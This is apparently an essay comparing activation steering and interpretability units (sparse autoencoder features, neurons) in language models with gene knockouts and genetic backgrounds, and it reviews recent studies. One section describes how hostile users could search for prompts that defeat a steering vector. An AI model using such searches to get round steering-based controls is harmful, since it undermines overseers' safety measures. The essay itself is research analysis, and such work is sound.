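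The proof starts from the fact that prompts consist of tokens from a finite vocabulary. One could therefore list all possible prompts, and each gives the model one state at a given layer and token. These states are isolated points in a continuous space, and almost all of the space lies between them. For a steered prompt s and any other prompt s′, let

g(θ) = ‖h̃(s; θ) − h(s′; θ)‖²

where θ stands for the model's weights, h̃ is the state with steering and h the state without. If g is zero, the two states coincide. Mishra and colleagues show that g is an analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it near every point. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, and randomly drawn weights have no chance of landing in such a set. It is therefore enough to find one choice of weights for which the states differ, and they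 construct one for every pair of prompts.

The usual steering vector is a difference of average activations, so it also depends analytically on the weights, and the argument still works. Someone could choose a vector that makes the steered state match another prompt's state at one token, but the two states would almost surely differ at the next token.

The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, random initial weights and a finite number of training steps. It also assumes exact arithmetic, although real models round their numbers.

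A state that no prompt can produce can still be close to states that prompts do produce. The theorem would hold even for a steering vector so short that it never changed a word of the output. The distance between the steered state and the states that prompts produce is what matters for behaviour. Mishra and colleagues leave that question to later work, but their experiments give some indication. In three models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer, they searched token by token for a prompt whose states matched a given set of states. The search recovered the original prompt from unsteered states. It found no match for steered states, and the nearest tokens were usually those of the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. Steering had apparently moved the states away from those of the original prompt without moving them towards those of another prompt.

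They also included up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour in the Llama model's prompt. With enough examples, the model behaved much as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. This is compatible with Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which adds the effects of steering and examples together, because the formula describes only the output.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights only on states that text produces, so it does not directly control what later layers do with states far from these. Strong steering can produce such states, which makes it less dependable than a gene knockout in this respect. Weak steering stays close to natural states, where the network's normal behaviour is a better guide to its effects.

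### Units that depend on the method

Groups that train sparse autoencoders on the same model may get different features, depending on the layer, the training texts and the number of features they allow, whereas laboratories that delete MET17 from yeast all delete the same stretch of DNA.

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained one autoencoder on each of the 18 layers of Geneformer and obtained 82,525 features. At any layer, only 2 to 3% of the features had a close match in the next layer, and no feature from the first layer had a match in the last six. These results make it hard to say what "the same feature" means even within one model.

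Some features may not reflect anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders, and even some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. The paper compares this to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures.

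This is a bigger problem for explaining a model than for steering it. A stored vector is an exact list of numbers, so adding it has the same effect whatever its label. But a statement such as "we turned down the deception feature" does not identify an intervention without the autoencoder, the layer and the strength.

### Whether single neurons are the better unit

Unlike a feature, a neuron is part of the network, so everyone who examines the same model finds the same neurons. A neuron in a feed-forward layer computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the residual stream. Researchers largely gave up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

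In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and whether weak activations are included.

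A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many small feed-forward networks, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that a model's computations are as sparse when described in terms of neurons as in terms of autoencoder features.

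inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation test in 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For someone who wants to know which parts of the background alter a vector's effect, the number matters more than the share, and 286,000 is a lot to check for one token.

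*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" after two prompts that have little in common, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

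A neuron of this kind resembles a gene more closely than an autoencoder feature does. In the simplest case, a gene specifies the same protein wherever it is active, and the rest of the cell determines when and how much of it is made. Similarly, the neuron's output vector is fixed and the context determines the amount. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a steering vector with a gate that depends on context, and reports that neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also let researchers compare a base model with its fine-tuned version part by part, as geneticists compare two strains, though separately trained models have no such shared parts.

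The case for neurons is not settled. In *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, about 64% of autoencoder features matched a known biological function, against about 34% for the raw activations. But those activations came from the residual stream, not from feed-forward neurons, so the comparison doesn't test neurons directly. Even if neurons are the right unit, steering will still depend on context. Later layers respond nonlinearly to whatever a neuron adds, and Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

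### Running the same case twice

Suppose half of the normal mice in a strain startle at a noise, and so do half of the mutants. The groups would look the same whether the mutation affected no mice or reversed every mouse's response. Inbreeding reduces this uncertainty, but only a network lets researchers run exactly the same case with and without the change.

Running the model on each prompt with and without steering gives the exact effect on the next token. The effect on longer replies is less clear because the steered and unsteered texts diverge. Still, a few hundred prompts are enough to show a range of individual effects that a geneticist could only infer.

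A developer can also make this comparison while the model is in use, by running the user's prompt with and without the vector before sending an answer. This roughly doubles the computation, and it prevents a reversal only if a person or program can tell which answer is better. A doctor can't first try a treatment on a copy of the patient, and this difference is the strongest reason to think that steering could be made more dependable than genetics suggests.

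Researchers can also record every activation without disturbing the run, whereas measuring a single cell's gene activity usually destroys the cell. And a network's weights stay fixed during use, so a vector's effect on a given prompt stays the same unless someone retrains the model. But Goel and colleagues had full access to their model, and their rankings of which feature would change an answer were still only modestly better than chance.

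### More varied backgrounds, some of them hostile

The widest screens of genetic backgrounds used 33 strains in mice and 169 genotypes in yeast. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different prompts of ten tokens. The number of possible genomes is also astronomical, but the important difference is that every strain descends from ancestors that survived and reproduced, which rules out most genomes that would not work. No such filter applies to prompts, which can mix languages, break off in the middle of a word or consist of random characters.

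Conclusions therefore depend heavily on which prompts a researcher examines. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this point about the Goodfire results. Researchers can learn little from averages over ordinary text about the unusual situations that gave them a reason to look inside models.

A deliberate search can find backgrounds that a large random sample lacks. Tigges and colleagues gave a language model written descriptions of neurons and had it write text to activate them. Some of this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The highest activation observed in a sample, which researchers often use to set steering strength, can therefore be well below what a prompt can produce. Tigges and colleagues were checking the descriptions, but an attacker could search in the same way for prompts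 on which a steering vector fails.

A hostile user can plan ways to defeat steering, and nothing comparable happens with mouse strains in an experiment. The nearest biological equivalent is probably a tumour that evolves resistance to a drug, but it depends on random mutations. Steering is therefore less dependable against hostile users than one would expect from any survey of strains. Mishra and colleagues proved that a user who can only write prompts cannot exactly reproduce a harmful state that a researcher created by steering, but such a user may still get the same behaviour another way.

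### Where backups come from

Redundant genes often begin as accidental copies. Mutations occur in every generation, so natural selection can sometimes favour a genome that tolerates them, although a backup that is rarely needed tends to decay. A neural network, by contrast, loses no parts during training unless its developers use dropout, so its redundancy has to be a by-product of something else, such as copy suppression.

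Ordinary training does not reward a network for resisting steering, so networks may counteract steering less systematically than cells counteract genetic changes. But robustness that arises by accident may also fail without warning, as it did when Tzanakakis and colleagues removed two rows from DNABERT-2 together, although removing either one alone was almost harmless. We can't use how often yeast recovers from a knockout to predict how often a network will compensate.

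### What an analogy can support

A sceptic could object that nothing about yeast is evidence about language models. The share of yeast genes whose effects vary between genotypes does not show how often a steering vector will fail in Llama. Anyone who looks for parallels between two complicated systems will find some. The most certain similarity is that both systems are nonlinear, which already implies context dependence without any evidence from genetics.

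The objection is right about numbers. The rarity of sign reversals in yeast, for example, could not have predicted how many inputs are anti-steerable.

Genetics can still supply hypotheses, measures and study designs that researchers can test in networks. Examples are the hypothesis that steering has hubs, epistasis as a measure, and the design of testing one change in 30 strains. In each case the evidence comes from the network, so its strength doesn't depend on where the idea came from.

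The dead salmon scan is useful in the same way. It suggests running each interpretability method on an untrained network as a control. The results of those runs are evidence about language models, though the scan itself is not. A poor analogy mainly wastes the time people spend testing bad hypotheses, provided they do test them.

### Networks trained on cells

Networks trained on biological data allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can alter a gene in a real cell and a feature in a network that models the cell. *Sparse Autoencoders for Single Cell Models* argues that biology offers a ground truth that language lacks, since decades of experiments have shown what many genes do.

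Kendiukhov made both kinds of change with Geneformer. The first experiment ablated 50 features with known biological themes, one at a time. In the median case, the ablation disturbed the network's output 2.36 times as much for genes in the feature's theme as for other genes. For the most specific feature, the ratio was 114.5. So inside the network, many features had roughly the effects we would expect from their names.

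The second experiment used cells in which other researchers had silenced one of 100 genes. Silencing changed at least one feature for 92 of the genes. Forty-eight of the 100 genes specify transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes. The features that changed matched the factor's known target genes in only three of these 48 cases. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control which. The true rate of matches may be somewhat higher, because the database of known targets is incomplete and the experiment used only 20 cells for each silenced gene.

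Kendiukhov then trained new autoencoders on cells from more tissues. At the same layer, the number of matches rose from three to five, but none of the original three reappeared. Kendiukhov takes the small, unsystematic gain as evidence that the network is the limiting factor. The loss of all three original matches also shows how much the findings can depend on the autoencoder.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Biological Foundation Models* reports a similar gap for attention heads. Ablating the 50 heads in Geneformer that best matched known gene regulation did not significantly worsen its predictions of how cells respond to a perturbation, while ablating 20 random heads did. Part of a network can therefore match known biology without being important for the prediction.

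Steering such a network can also have the opposite of the expected effect. *Steering single features* (2026) describes two features in a model called AIDO.Cell. Turning up a feature associated with B cells, a type of immune cell, raised the predicted activity of B-cell genes. Turning up a feature associated with defence against viruses lowered the predicted activity of antiviral genes, and reversing the feature's sign raised their predicted activity. Many real genes repress others, so a negative effect is not necessarily a mistake, but the feature's label did not indicate that the effect would be negative. The experiment compared the steered predictions only with unsteered ones. Comparing them with cells in which researchers had switched on the antiviral genes would show whether the steered network predicts what a real cell would do.
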